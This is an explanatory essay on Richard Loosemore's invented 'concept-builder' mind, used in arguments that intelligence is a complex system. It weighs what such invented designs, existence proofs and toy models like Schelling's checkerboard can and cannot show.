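# Invented mind designs in arguments about the complexity of intelligence, and when they count as evidence

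## What is the concept-builder example, and what argument was it meant to serve?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a made-up system, explain how it would behave, and draw a lesson about what intelligence requires or how engineers should pursue it. The concept-builder example is one such system. Richard Loosemore, a researcher in AI and cognitive science, described it in a message to the AGI mailing list. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can deal with the whole range of problems people deal with. Loosemore apparently wrote the message in 2008, no later than mid-July, since the list's archive numbers it before Porter (2008), *Response to Abram Demski message of Monday, July 14, 2008 10:59 AM*.

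By then Loosemore had been warning for about two years of a flaw in how AI researchers work, which he called the complex systems problem. Readers kept misunderstanding him, so in this message he set the argument aside and gave an example of how the problem might affect an attempt to build a mind. He called it "only a made-up example" and asked readers to take it as "just an illustration".

### The invented mind

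Loosemore imagined that evolution, while improving the design of simple nervous systems, found a mechanism called the concept-builder unit, or CB unit. The units compete with one another all the time and spend much of their energy doing so. Loosemore described their other behaviors in human terms. Most units "fall asleep", so only a minority are active at any moment. Some "have babies", meaning they generate new units. Some become "obsessed" with what a small cluster of other units is doing. He called the result "organized mayhem". A mind made of such units is a CB system.

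That is nearly the whole specification. Loosemore did not say how a contest between units is decided, how many units there are or how they connect to eyes or hands, so nobody could program a CB system from his description. His argument depends mainly on what happens when somebody examines one.

An observer who could see inside would not notice much mayhem. The units would appear to represent concepts, such as Loosemore's examples of [chair], [upside-down] and [desperation], and a new unit would look like two old concepts joined into one. Loosemore noted that people can already look inside to a limited extent, by introspection. After enough of these observations, the observer would come to think the system orderly and fairly easy to understand. The observations could all be correct, since the units do behave in regular ways much of the time. The observer's only mistake would be to suppose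 that this regular behaviour is what makes the system intelligent.

An engineer now takes over from the observer and builds a cleaned-up version that keeps the understandable parts and drops those that seem to serve no purpose. Every unit has a precise meaning, and new units arise by a precise procedure. The engineer would say that the redesign only removes noise and inefficiency left by evolution.

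In Loosemore's story, the cleaned-up version fails because the original worked through disorderly competition, and its intelligence "would drop like a stone" if someone removed certain of those mechanisms. He compared it to an ecology, where competing species keep one another in balance without cooperating. Removing the species that looked useless could upset that balance.

Loosemore then added that a CB system need not be completely chaotic, a point he thought many people missed. It could be 99% understandable, with a remaining 1% that appears to have no meaningful purpose. The figures are illustrative and stand for "nearly all" and "very little". In a separate exchange, he suggested that the remainder might be a few mechanisms that maintain certain parameters, which mean nothing at the level of objects and actions but hold the system together.

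This milder variant makes the engineer's position worse. If a mind were disorderly throughout, researchers would see early on that their tidy designs left most of it out. In the 99% case, they keep succeeding, and each success gives them reason to expect that the same methods will work on the last part.

Loosemore anticipated the reply that the builder could get the cleaned-up version mostly working and deal with the 1% afterwards. The builder might find out what the odd mechanisms do in the natural system and make a substitute, or might simply adjust parameters until performance rises. He rejected both approaches because, he argued, there is "no relationship" between what the builder wants the missing mechanisms to do and what those mechanisms look like. Knowing what a mechanism must do would then not help the builder find it, and the builder would have to search through all possible mechanisms.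 Even that search could fail, because there might be no addition that would bring this cleaned-up version up to the level of the natural system.

If the missing part amounted to 100 independent yes-or-no choices, there would be 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. The builder would face a search on that scale only if a nearly correct combination performed no better than a random one. If each correct choice improved the system a little, the builder could keep the changes that helped and would need a few hundred tests at most. In Loosemore's own story, evolution reached the CB system from simpler nervous systems, presumably by keeping what worked, which suggests that a path of successive improvements led there from at least one starting point. He has to maintain that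 no such path, or none short enough to follow, leads there from the engineer's starting point.

### Complex systems and the global-local disconnect

Loosemore's reason for expecting no relationship between the job and the mechanism came from complex systems research, which studies how large numbers of interacting parts behave together. The field uses "complex" in a technical sense. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, because engineers can work out from the properties of its parts what the whole will do.

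Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, a set of messages to an earlier mailing list, asked readers to picture many fairly simple elements that exchange messages and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically when run, and others lock into one state. A few show large-scale order, some of which does not appear to follow, by any mathematical analysis, from the rules the elements obey. These few are complex systems, a term used from here on for systems whose overall regularities cannot be derived by analysis from the rules their parts follow. The global-local disconnect is the absence of a derivable relation between the rules of the parts (the local level) and the behaviour of the whole (the global level).

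His standard example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The rules cover only single cells and their eight neighbours, yet anyone who runs the game soon sees larger patterns on the grid. One is the glider, a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal, and so travels across the grid. Stationary patterns called guns send out streams of gliders, although no rule involves travelling or sending anything out.

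It is easy to check that a glider moves by applying the rules four times. Loosemore asked for something harder, a set of equations that would take in the rules and produce descriptions of all the regular forms, including those nobody has seen yet. He held that such a function "does not exist". He gave no proof, but appealed to the view, which he said many mathematicians hold, that the problems mathematics can solve are a tiny part of the problems one can write down.

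In 2007, another member of the AGI list objected that a researcher who runs many simulations and searches them for patterns has explained or predicted those patterns, so the supposed disconnect disappears. Loosemore (2007) answered with a comparison to Newton. He said that explanation involves first proposing a mechanism and then showing that it produces the observed behaviour. Several people besides Newton suspected that gravity weakens with the square of distance, but Newton could prove that such a force makes planets move in ellipses. The link between the law and the orbit was compact enough that a person could also reason backward from the shape of the orbit to a good guess about the law. If the orbits had instead had some bizarre shape that came from exchanges among five million species of particle, and only a full simulation could reveal that shape, Newton would have had no way to arrive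 at a hypothesis worth testing.

Loosemore's question "at the heart of the matter" was whether Conway could have worked in this backward direction, writing down the patterns he wanted to see and then finding the rules that generate them. Let *R* be a set of local rules and *B*(*R*) the global behaviour that results. Simulation yields *B*(*R*) for one *R* at a time. A designer starts with a desired behaviour *b* and needs an *R* such that *B*(*R*) = *b*. If *B* has a compact form, the designer may be able to solve for *R*. Otherwise, the designer can only propose an *R*, run it, compare the result with *b*, and try again. Loosemore's critic may well have been right that simulation counts as explanation, but Loosemore was talking about designers, and simulation would not have helped them much.

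### The complex systems problem as a conditional

Loosemore was explicit that the complex systems problem has the form of an "if" and a "then", and he put both words in capitals. The two parts are these:

- The if-part: intelligent systems are complex systems, so that a global-local disconnect separates the mechanisms of a mind from its intelligence.
- The then-part: the usual way of designing AI cannot produce an intelligent system.

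Loosemore used "the usual way" to mean, roughly, that researchers decide what behaviour they want, work back to mechanisms that ought to produce it, get those working in narrow circumstances, and then extend and adjust the design for harder ones. His favourite target in 2006 was the Bayesian approach, in which a system revises its degrees of belief by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Its supporters wanted the whole machine to reason this way, so they gave its parts the same kind of rules. Loosemore replied that the parts of a complex system almost never behave the way the whole does. A Bayesian design might work well with a few well-structured pieces of knowledge supplied by its programmers, then gradually stop working as it had to learn more for itself. He compared the designers to people laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where the tiles seem to fit as long as the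 area is small.

The "then" part of the argument is about a method. Loosemore explicitly denied believing that AGI was impossible and said that other approaches would succeed. The approach he recommended in his published work was systematic experiment, in which researchers build many systems and record how changes in local mechanisms affect global performance.

Loosemore's complex systems problem is a conditional, so a person could accept it and still expect ordinary AI research to succeed, on the ground that intelligent systems are not complex systems in his sense. Others have disputed that the conclusion follows from the condition. One critic of his earlier paper observed that programmers have known since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no general method predicts what a program will do, yet they still write working programs, which suggests that AI programs need not be different. Loosemore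 answered that his point was an empirical one about systems whose parts depend on one another in tangled, nonlinear ways, and did not rely on results about what is computable. He thought that every serious proposal for an intelligent system contained such parts somewhere.

That last opinion is his main reason for the if-part, but the CB example does not contain it. The example assumes the if-part by stipulating that evolution built a mind with a global-local disconnect, which an engineer then runs into. The story shows how a research programme could go well for years and still have no route to its goal. Its details about sleeping or quarrelling units don't bear on how likely our own research programmes are to be in that position.

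### What Loosemore concluded from the example

Loosemore drew the general moral himself, and he drew it with a "may". Evolution searched among possible mechanisms and found a class of systems that work. It may be that the only systems anywhere that can match human intelligence contain a small share of "weirdness" that happens to balance out, and that no cleaned-up version works. A would-be builder then has three options:

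1. Build a cleaned-up version and hope that it works as it stands. If the story matches the real situation, it never will.
2. Build a cleaned-up version and then search for the odd mechanisms that it lacks. This could conceivably succeed, but the builder might need a computer the size of a planet and as much time as evolution took. Loosemore added that even a billionth of that effort would "still take forever".
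3. Build a system as close as possible to the human cognitive system, on the ground that evolution has already done the hard part, and close the remaining gap by adjusting parameters.

He thought many AI researchers had chosen the first option. As the extreme case, he named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk with whom he had quarrelled on the SL4 list, and who he said refused to consider the problem. He placed Ben Goertzel, who was leading an AGI project called Novamente, among the "more enlightened" researchers who had taken the second option. He recommended the third.

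The third option fits poorly with the rest of the example. A member of the list replied that a monkey's brain is already close to a human one, and he doubted that closeness would be enough. The same problem affects any close copy, because if 1% of the mechanisms can decide whether a mind works, a copy that is 99% faithful may lack exactly those mechanisms. An imitator who does not know which features matter cannot tell a near copy from a useless one. Expecting a similar design to perform similarly assumes a dependable relation between local mechanisms and global behaviour, but the example describes a system in which that relation has broken down. Loosemore could reply that an imitator at least starts near a design known to work, whereas the builder of a cleaned-up version may have started where there is no solution. That is a real advantage, but its size depends on how far a working design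 can vary before it stops working, which he did not estimate.

Loosemore closed the message with three conclusions. The first is that his argument concerns risk. He asked how likely complexity is, and what researchers stand to lose if they ignore the problem and it turns out to be real. He judged the risk so high that "we should assume the worst", but he did not claim that intelligent systems are definitely complex or that complexity would definitely be catastrophic for AI research. This is consistent with a postscript he had written two years earlier, which cited "overwhelming indications" that a full AGI would be complex but conceded that it might not be.

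According to the second conclusion, nobody will ever be able to establish how large the risk is, so researchers must choose a method without knowing it. Loosemore's reason, given in another discussion, is that if the problem were real and researchers ignored it, they would never see clear evidence of it, because they could always blame their difficulties on not having worked on AI for long enough. The first two conclusions are consistent, since a person can think a risk serious without being able to put a number on it. But "so high" then rests on Loosemore's own judgment, and if the second conclusion is right, no measurement can settle the matter for a reader who judges differently.

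His third conclusion is that the record of AI up to 2008, fifty years of promising starts and abandoned approaches, is exactly what one would expect if the complex systems problem were real. How strongly this record supports him depends on how well other explanations, such as slow computers or AI simply being harder than people had thought, account for it.

### Illustration and empirical claim

An illustration describes a case to make a claim or a pattern of reasoning clear, without presenting the case as a fact about the world. An empirical claim is a statement about how actual systems are, which observation could support or undermine. "Suppose that evolution hit upon CB units" is part of an illustration. Loosemore (2013) made an empirical claim in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* when he wrote that human cognition is "almost certainly a partial complex system". The two are easily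 confused here because the 99% variant of the CB system illustrates a partial complex system, and a reader who knows that example may feel that the later claim has already been argued for.

This distinction determines which objections are fair. Pointing out that neuroscientists have never found a CB unit does not refute Loosemore, because he did not say that they had or would, and he could replace the units with another invented mechanism without changing the complex systems problem. The story also doesn't support the if-part just because it is vivid or easy to imagine. Someone who has to choose between his first option and his third, and who has money or a career to commit, needs some idea of how probable it is that real minds are complex systems, whereas the CB example only shows what would follow if they were.

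## Which parts of the example illustrate, and which parts assert?

Loosemore presented his whole message as an illustration, but some of its sentences could be true only if real minds work in a certain way. A scale of the claims a reader might take from the story helps to identify those sentences. These claims all concern the CB system's key property, which is that its intelligence depends on mechanisms that look pointless and whose form nobody could work out from what they do.

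### Four claims of rising strength

1. The possibility claim: a system with the key property could exist.
2. The class claim: many systems, made of different parts, share the property, so it is not a quirk of one design.
3. The human claim: the human mind is one of these systems.
4. The universal claim: every system with human-level intelligence, natural or artificial, is one of them.

Each claim implies those above it, and none implies those below it. They also need different kinds of support.

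A consistent description gives some support to the possibility claim, and a working system with the property would prove it. Adding detail to that one system doesn't support the class claim. Supporting the class claim requires explaining which features of the members produce the property, or building many different systems and finding that the property recurs.

The claim about humans needs observations of people. Suppose neuroscientists found a brain mechanism with no apparent purpose and saw that patients who lost it could no longer reason. That would be a start, but they would see the same result if the mechanism were intelligible and nobody had understood it yet. They would still have to show that knowing what the mechanism does gives no guidance about its form.

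The universal claim covers minds that nobody has built or imagined, so no number of examples could establish it. That would take an argument about what intelligence itself requires. One simple machine with human-level intelligence would refute the universal claim, but not the claim about human minds.

Loosemore's condition that "intelligent systems are of a certain sort" could refer to all intelligent systems or only the ones we know. His lesson for engineers, that today's methods cannot succeed, requires the universal claim or something close to it. If the human mind had the key property and other possible minds did not, a cleaned-up design might still work. The claim about human minds is enough to support the lesson he drew for psychologists in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, that researchers who look only for the best model of each separate aspect of cognition will produce models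 that never converge on a unified theory.

### The message, sentence by sentence

An invented example can contain stipulations, conditionals and assertions, and grammar is only a rough guide to which is which. The author decides what to stipulate, so a reader can object to a stipulation only as incoherent or irrelevant. A conditional commits the author to a link between two states of affairs, but not to the claim that either one holds. An assertion commits the author to a claim about how things are.

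The story opens with "Suppose", which applies to the description that follows. When Loosemore writes in the present tense that the units fight, sleep and multiply, he is still stipulating, as a novelist does. Within this stipulation, he adds a conditional claim that if we could look inside a CB system, we would notice units that appear to represent concepts.

He added a bracketed note to that conditional, saying that we can already do this to a limited extent by introspection. But introspection shows people only their own minds, so the note, read literally, can be true only if the reader's mind is a CB system. That is stronger than even the human claim, because a mind could have the key property without containing any CB units.

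The note also has a milder reading. Loosemore's supposition was about evolution and early nervous systems, from which our own descend, so perhaps he wanted the reader to imagine being a CB mind within the story. Still, an author who labels a remark as a note is usually speaking outside the story, and Loosemore switched here from what we *would* see to what we *can* do.

The note also invites readers to check its description by introspection, but the first half would seem confirmed whether or not units were fighting underneath. Readers will find a concept of a chair and may well notice two ideas combining into a new one. By Loosemore's own account, an observer would notice little of the fighting anyway.

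The engineer's temptation to tidy up is again part of the story. Loosemore then writes "It turns out" that the evolved system worked because of the mayhem. People use that phrase to report discoveries, but this is a stipulation, the most important one in the example, and he could as easily have stipulated that the mayhem was waste. The comparison with an ecology that follows does assert that real ecologies stay in balance because no species cooperates with any other. Flowers and the bees that pollinate them are an exception, but the analogy requires only that competition does much of the balancing.

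When Loosemore introduced the 99% variant, he wrote that he "would not expect" things to be nearly as drastic as in an ecology. This remark makes more sense as a judgement about real minds than as part of the example, because an author can decide what happens in an example he makes up.

Loosemore's answer to the builder who hopes to add the last 1% later is harder to classify as illustration or assertion. He says such a builder "will find" no relationship between what the missing mechanisms do and what they look like. This does not follow from anything he has stipulated so far. A system might depend on a delicate balance among competing units, yet maintain that balance with a mechanism an engineer would recognise as readily as a thermostat. Loosemore is therefore either adding a stipulation, which would show nothing about a real builder's prospects, or relying on the class claim he brings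 in from complex systems research, which would need support from outside the story.

He then offers to summarise his last two paragraphs, which were about the CB system and someone trying to rebuild it. The summary is instead about evolution, which "discovered a class of systems that work", and about which systems in the whole universe can match human intelligence. A reader who expects a shorter version of the story can easily miss that the subject has changed from one invented mind to all possible minds.

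Loosemore writes "may well be", so he does not assert the universal claim outright. If the phrase means "for all anyone knows", the claim needs almost no support, but it is just as acceptable to say that, for all anyone knows, some cleaned-up version works. If it means "quite probably", the claim could justify caution, but he needs to give reasons for the probability. His later advice to assume the worst requires something closer to the second meaning, unless he thinks that even a remote chance of failure would justify a change of method.

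He is more careful in the list of three options that follows, where he repeats for each one the condition that the circumstances he has described actually hold. But his third option is to build "a version of the CB system" as close as possible to the human cognitive system, and copying people produces a CB system only if people have one. His reason is that evolution has already done the hard work, which is true on any ordinary view of the mind. However, this supports copying the odd-looking parts too only if those parts might matter, as the claim about humans implies.

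Loosemore follows the options with several assertions about what AI researchers do and how their field has fared. In the last sentence, he says the failures of AI are what one would expect if the problem were "as real as I think it is". Although he had disclaimed certainty, the phrase shows that he thinks his story's central condition holds in the real world.

### How John Rose read the example

Loosemore was answering John Rose, a list member who had asked whether it takes a complex system to know a complex system. Rose gave the example of weather prediction. An AGI could not simulate everything, he said, so perhaps its own cognition had to include some complex activity. It also annoyed him that complexity seemed essential to an AGI from one angle and unnecessary from another.

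In his reply to the CB message, Rose first treated the CB system as a candidate design. He wrote that his own thinking did not involve CB units "yet", so any organized mayhem in it would take a different form. He accepted the possibility claim when he granted that a reliance on complexity was possible. When he said that the account made sense in terms of evolution finding the right combination, he was assessing the story as natural history.

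Rose then looked for real instances. He said that an engineer who designs a complicated circuit with much theory and little hands-on experience has to control the deviations of actual components before the circuit works, so success depends on clean design. He believed that there were also circuits of the opposite kind, which work through the interplay of complex subsystems and were discovered rather than designed, but he could not think of one offhand. A real example would have given the class claim some support, provided the people who found it could not have derived the circuit from its function.

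Next Rose asked why the complex ingredient is there, and added in brackets "if it is". He wondered whether someone could derive it from the complexity found in nature, whether calculating it would simply take too much computing power, and whether people were using the wrong mathematics. In the story, the ingredient is there because Loosemore put it there, so Rose's question makes sense only as a question about actual minds.

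A few lines later, and now without brackets, Rose felt that the human brain had to evolve through the "messy data space of nature" and that it partly reflects the complexity of that past environment. He was explaining why the claim about the human brain would be true, but neither man had offered evidence in the exchange that it was. He also asked whether other forms of intelligence would share the brain's complexity or whether their complexity would depend on the environment in which each evolved, which bears on the universal claim.

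Rose was careful to keep the condition in view for much of his reply, and wrote that the problem would be a serious obstacle *if* it was as Loosemore described. Loosemore's story began with the evolution of nervous systems and ended with advice to copy the human one, so it was natural for Rose to weigh it as a hypothesis about both.

### Does the example borrow support or only explain?

On a charitable reading, Loosemore kept his evidence separate from his example, and readers like Rose confused the two. In the message, he said that he was giving an example "rather than what the argument is". The argument appears in a comment he left on a blog in 2008. There he first gave his reasons for thinking that intelligent systems are complex. He then asked how the complexity might show itself, and described a mind made of sensible units held together by a few inexplicable mechanisms. The CB example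 corresponds to this second step, so the argument would lose no evidence without it.

When someone in a later online discussion dismissed him with a "No", Loosemore replied that he had argued his case in two published papers, one of which was the *Manifesto*. The two papers differ in how much they claim. In the earlier one, he called it "arguable" that intelligent systems must involve some complexity, which leans towards the universal claim. He reserved "almost certainly" for the human cognitive system. The CB message alone does not show that he was more confident about human cognition than about intelligent systems in general.

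A critic can accept all this and still object that the story is more convincing than it should be. Someone who reads only the message has little reason to accept the advice to assume the worst, except the story and AI's record of failures. The sleeping and quarrelling units make the story easier to picture, but if it is a hypothesis about what evolution did, each extra detail is one more thing that could be false.

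The same example could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose that evolution happened to produce CB units, that an engineer tidied them up, and that the new version worked better because the fighting was left over from an earlier stage of evolution. This story is as coherent as Loosemore's and no harder to imagine. Neither the description of the units nor the familiar experience of having concepts makes his ending more probable. A reader who infers a population of fighting units from that experience is inferring a mechanism from a surface description, much as the Bayesian designers Loosemore criticised did.

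The charitable reading is probably what Loosemore intended. It fits most of his sentences, but it fits the note on introspection and the advice to copy the human design much less well. Both depend on the claim about humans, and readers have to go to his other writings for that.

### Signs that an illustration has begun to carry a factual claim

Several turns of phrase in the CB message would be worth noticing in any argument from an invented mind:

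- "We can" or "we know" appears among sentences about what we would see.
- The author reports an expectation or a discovery about something he made up.
- The reader's own mind, or the human brain, turns up as an instance of the invented system.
- The subject widens from one system to a class, and then to the only systems that could work, with no new argument along the way.
- The author gives practical advice and does not repeat the "if" on which it depends.

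None of these signs is conclusive, since people often tell made-up stories in the indicative. A more reliable check is whether the author would have to withdraw the sentence if the human mind turned out to contain nothing like what it describes. Loosemore could keep the sentence about most CB units being asleep, but he would have to withdraw the one about introspection.

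## What can an invented design establish without any data?

A single case can sometimes settle a claim about what is possible. If someone says that no machine can learn, one machine that learns proves them wrong, no matter how rare such machines are or whether people learn the same way. An argument that shows something is possible by producing an instance of it is called an existence proof. An invented mind like the CB system could serve as an existence proof without any data about real minds, but only against certain kinds of claim, and only if the design really is an instance of what the claim says is impossible.

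### What one instance can prove

Let G stand for some ability, such as reasoning as well as a person does, and let X stand for a type of design.

| Claim | Written out | What one instance can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of type X can do G. | For every x, if x is of type X, then x cannot do G. | Refute it, if the instance is of type X and does G. |
| Only designs of type X can do G. | For every x, if x can do G, then x is of type X. | Refute it, if the instance does G and is not of type X. |
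| All designs of type X can do G. | For every x, if x is of type X, then x can do G. | Refute it by failing, but never prove it. |
| Most designs of type X can do G. | More than half of the designs of type X can do G. | Neither prove nor refute it. |
| The human mind is of type X. | h is of type X, where h is the human mind. | Nothing, unless the instance is the human mind. |

Claims that begin with "nothing" or "only" cover every case, so one exception makes them false. One success cannot establish a claim about "all" cases, and a claim about "most" cases requires some kind of count.

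If an engineer built a CB system that reasoned as well as a person, it would refute the claims that disorderly competition can never produce intelligence and that only tidy designs, with a purpose for every part, can be intelligent. It would not show how many intelligent systems are disorderly, or whether we are among them. Nor would it support the claim that every system with human-level intelligence has the CB system's key property, because existence proofs can only count against universal claims.

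### Four models from the history of psychology

Psychologists have used existence proofs for about a century. *Learning from the existence of models* (Schlimm, 2009) examines four cases in which a model overturned a belief about what was possible.

In the 1920s, some biologists and psychologists were vitalists, who held that living behaviour depends on a special force or soul that no mechanism could replace. The American psychologist Clark Hull disagreed and set out to build a machine that learned. He wanted to reproduce Ivan Pavlov's conditioned reflex, in which a dog that repeatedly hears a bell when it gets food eventually salivates at the bell alone. Hull's device had a light bulb and two switches, one standing for the food and the other for the bell. At first only the food switch lit the bulb. Turning on both switches together charged an electric cell, and after enough repetitions the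 bell switch lit the bulb by itself. The learned response grew stronger with more pairings and faded after a long period without them, as Pavlov had found with dogs.

The device showed that this sort of learning does not require a vital force. Hull did not claim that a dog's nerves worked like his circuit, and he pointed out which features of Pavlov's reflexes he had failed to reproduce.

In the early 1950s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter questioned the common belief that complex behaviour needs a vast number of brain cells. He suspected that rich connections between cells mattered more. To test this, he built wheeled robots, known as tortoises, with only two functional units, each simulating one brain cell. Their only sensors were a photoelectric cell and an electrical contact, yet they could find a light in a room and steer around obstacles to reach it. The audience at their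 first public showing was very surprised to learn how few components they had.

Schlimm writes that Grey Walter demonstrated with his tortoises that his hypothesis was correct. By Schlimm's own logic, this claim is too strong. The tortoises refuted the claim that behaviour of this complexity needs many components, but they could not show that real brains get their abilities from rich connections.

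Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver and compared its steps with what people said when they thought aloud over the same logic problems. The program did fairly well, and they took this as proof that a mechanism can solve problems by reasoning. Later they proposed that the ability to carry out certain symbolic processes is necessary and sufficient for thinking. Schlimm points out that no set of successful programs could establish this, which is why Newell and Simon offered it only as a hypothesis.

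The last case is perceptrons, simple networks of artificial neurons that Frank Rosenblatt trained to associate inputs with outputs. Their success refuted the view that computers can learn only the associations a programmer has explicitly written in. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons could learn only a restricted class of tasks. They added that there was no reason to suppose the virtues of these networks would carry over to networks with more layers, and research in the area almost stopped. In the 1980s, David Rumelhart and his colleagues found a way to train networks with more layers and said this pessimism had been misplaced.

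Schlimm counts this as the refutation of an impossibility claim. But strictly speaking, Minsky and Papert had not ruled out the extension, so Rumelhart and his colleagues showed only that an expectation was wrong. The theorem about single-layer perceptrons still holds, because Minsky and Papert proved it for every network of that kind.

None of these models ended the wider debate about minds and machines. A critic could accept that a machine did what its builder said but still deny that this was really learning or intelligence. Hull predicted that the vitalists would retreat to less accessible parts of psychology as machines succeeded in the others. So an existence proof also requires some agreement on what counts as an instance.

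### Building a design and describing one

Loosemore described the CB system but did not build it. A built machine can fail. Hull's bulb might have stayed dark, and the tortoises might have driven in circles. A built machine can also do something its builder did not foresee, as when one of Grey Walter's later robots learned defensive reflexes. The CB units cannot surprise Loosemore, because they do whatever he says they do.

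A design can be an existence proof without being built in hardware if its behaviour follows from its description. Newell and Simon's model was a program, and Schlimm compares all four cases with Eugenio Beltrami's and Felix Klein's models of non-Euclidean geometries, in which Euclid's parallel postulate fails. Those models were descriptions, yet they showed that the new geometries were consistent, because other mathematicians could check that the points and lines in them obeyed the axioms. Conway's glider is also an existence proof, since anyone can apply the rules with a pencil and see it move. Nobody can do this with the CB system, because Loosemore's description leaves out the rules.

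The tortoises also show that guesses about a mechanism based on its behaviour can be wrong. Their audience saw complicated behaviour and imagined complicated machinery. Loosemore's observer makes the opposite mistake and takes a disorderly machine for an orderly one. People could make either mistake, but Grey Walter had a real machine to show that his audience had made the first.

### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

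An author can use a design to explain something without claiming that the design exists. Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which describe how it does come about. A how-actually explanation has the form "*p* because *q*", where *p* is the phenomenon and *q* is the proposed cause. It fails if *q* never happened, or if *q* happened but something else produced *p*. Someone who offers a how-possibly explanation claims only that "*p* because *q*" is possible.

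Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, traces the idea of how-possibly explanation to William Dray, who wrote in the 1950s about explanation in history. For Dray, such an explanation shows why an event "need not have caused surprise". The CB story does this well for a research programme that keeps succeeding but never reaches its goal.

Philosophers disagree about whether how-possibly and how-actually explanations differ in kind. Patrick Forber agreed with Dray that they do. Robert Brandon put them on a continuum, so that a how-possibly explanation turns into a how-actually one as people gather evidence for its assumptions. On Brandon's view, the CB story could become a how-actually explanation with enough evidence. But Loosemore thought nobody would ever be able to establish how large the risk was, and in that case the story might never become one.

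Loosemore's story would have been no closer to an account of how minds actually work if he had added details such as how long a CB unit sleeps. Carl Craver held that a how-actually model must correctly describe the details of a mechanism, but Bokulich argues that the amount of detail doesn't determine whether a model is how-actually. Her example is tiger bush, striped vegetation found in dry regions such as southwest Niger. Scientists can be fairly sure of its mechanism when they describe it abstractly, but they become less sure as they add detail.

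Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, apply the distinction to toy models, which are very simple and highly idealised. They call a toy model embedded if it is a model of a well-confirmed theory, and autonomous if it is not. One embedded model includes only the Sun and a single planet. Newton's laws yield the planet's elliptical orbit, and astronomers can use the same laws to calculate how much the rest of the solar system matters. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that embedded toy models give how-actually understanding if certain conditions hold, while some important autonomous ones are best read as giving how-possibly understanding.

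Nguyen (2020) is more optimistic. In *It's not a game*, he argues that a toy model can represent its target accurately if people interpret it correctly, because it trades precision for generality.

If the CB system is a toy model at all, it is an autonomous one, because no confirmed theory of the mind yields its behaviour. Nguyen's defence would not help much, since a modeller needs a result before interpreting it.

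### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation in cities is an autonomous toy model that does have a result. Two types of agent, say triangles and circles, start at random positions on a grid with some empty squares. An agent stays where it is if at least one-third of its neighbours are of its own type. Otherwise it moves to an empty square where that condition holds.

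Suppose a triangle has six neighbours, two of them triangles. That is exactly the third it requires, so it stays. If one of those two triangles then moves away, only one of the remaining five neighbours is a triangle, so the first triangle leaves too. Suppose it settles beside a circle that had two circles among its six neighbours. The circle now has two in seven, or about 29%, so it also leaves. Each move can cause further moves in both the old neighbourhood and the new one, while agents who have gathered among their own type have little reason to leave. After relatively few rounds, the triangles and circles occupy separate clusters, although every agent would have stayed in a neighbourhood where two-thirds of the residents were of the other type.

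Schelling's model included a mild preference and no rule about clusters, yet it produced segregation. This counted against the hypothesis that only racist preferences produce segregation. Because that hypothesis allows no other cause, one counterexample should be enough to refute it.

The hypothesis was about cities, however, and the calculation proves only what happens on a grid. As Reutlinger and colleagues point out, Schelling assumed that every agent knows the colour of its neighbours and can move whenever it is dissatisfied, and that income and education make no difference. The people of Chicago also never started from a random distribution. It therefore takes a further argument to show that the same thing could happen in a city.

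### Is a credible story evidence of possibility?

The economist Robert Sugden proposed that the further argument rests on credibility. We recognise Schelling's checkerboard cities as places that could exist, much as we recognise the world of a realistic novel. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff developed the comparison, arguing that the imagined world must be consistent and detailed enough, and that events in it must develop plausibly from their starting conditions. The individual assumptions can be unrealistic as long as they fit together. According to this credibility thesis, a model's credibility is evidence that its result is possible.

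The thesis would suit Loosemore, whose story is coherent enough. But Sjölin Wirling objects in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* that a story about something impossible can be just as credible. One of Sjölin Wirling's examples is Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, in which the police use people who can see the future to arrest criminals before they commit crimes. Another is an early twentieth-century story about a massive generator that disturbs the ether, the substance physicists once thought carried light. A reader who did not know that physicists had abandoned the ether would have had no reason to find that story incredible.

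She considers two ways to save the thesis. Its defenders could say that models are credible in a sense that doesn't apply to novels. But then they could no longer appeal to our experience with fiction, which was the reason for thinking that we can judge credibility at all. Or they could require anyone who judges a model to have the right background knowledge, but then they would have to say what that knowledge is and how people acquire it.

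Schelling wanted to show that segregation without racist preferences is possible in societies, not merely consistent with physics. Philosophers have yet to define this narrower kind of possibility precisely, and knowing the laws of nature would not be enough to judge it. Loosemore's readers face the same difficulty. A CB system might be free of contradiction, consistent with physics, or something that evolution could have produced from early nervous systems. Only the last would give an engineer much reason to worry about how people think, and the story's plausibility is a poor guide to whether that is true.

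A novel written in 1950 about someone who finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem could have been entirely credible, but Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s showed that no such counterexample can exist. The ending of the CB story could be impossible in the same way. Once someone has fixed a system's rules and the standard it must meet, there is a fact about whether any tidier set of rules would meet that standard, even if nobody knows it. For any such system, either Loosemore's ending or the opposite ending is impossible, even though both make equally good stories.

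### Learning what is possible from similar things

In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, Sjölin Wirling (2022) later gave her own answer, starting from Sónia Roca-Royes's view that we learn what is possible for one thing from what has actually happened to similar things. For example, if several horses of Joey's breed and size have jumped a 1.3-metre fence, you have reason to think that Joey could too. The similarity has to be relevant to the question, so the fact that a mare has given birth is no evidence that Joey, a stallion, could.

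This method fails when nothing similar has happened yet, as with the spread of a new virus. Sjölin Wirling suggests that scientists can then create a similar case themselves by building a model, and infer what is possible for the target from what actually happens in the model. The inference is justified if the model resembles the target in the respects that matter. A defender of Schelling would therefore argue that real residents respond to their neighbours in a similar enough way to his agents, instead of appealing to how believable the checkerboard seems.

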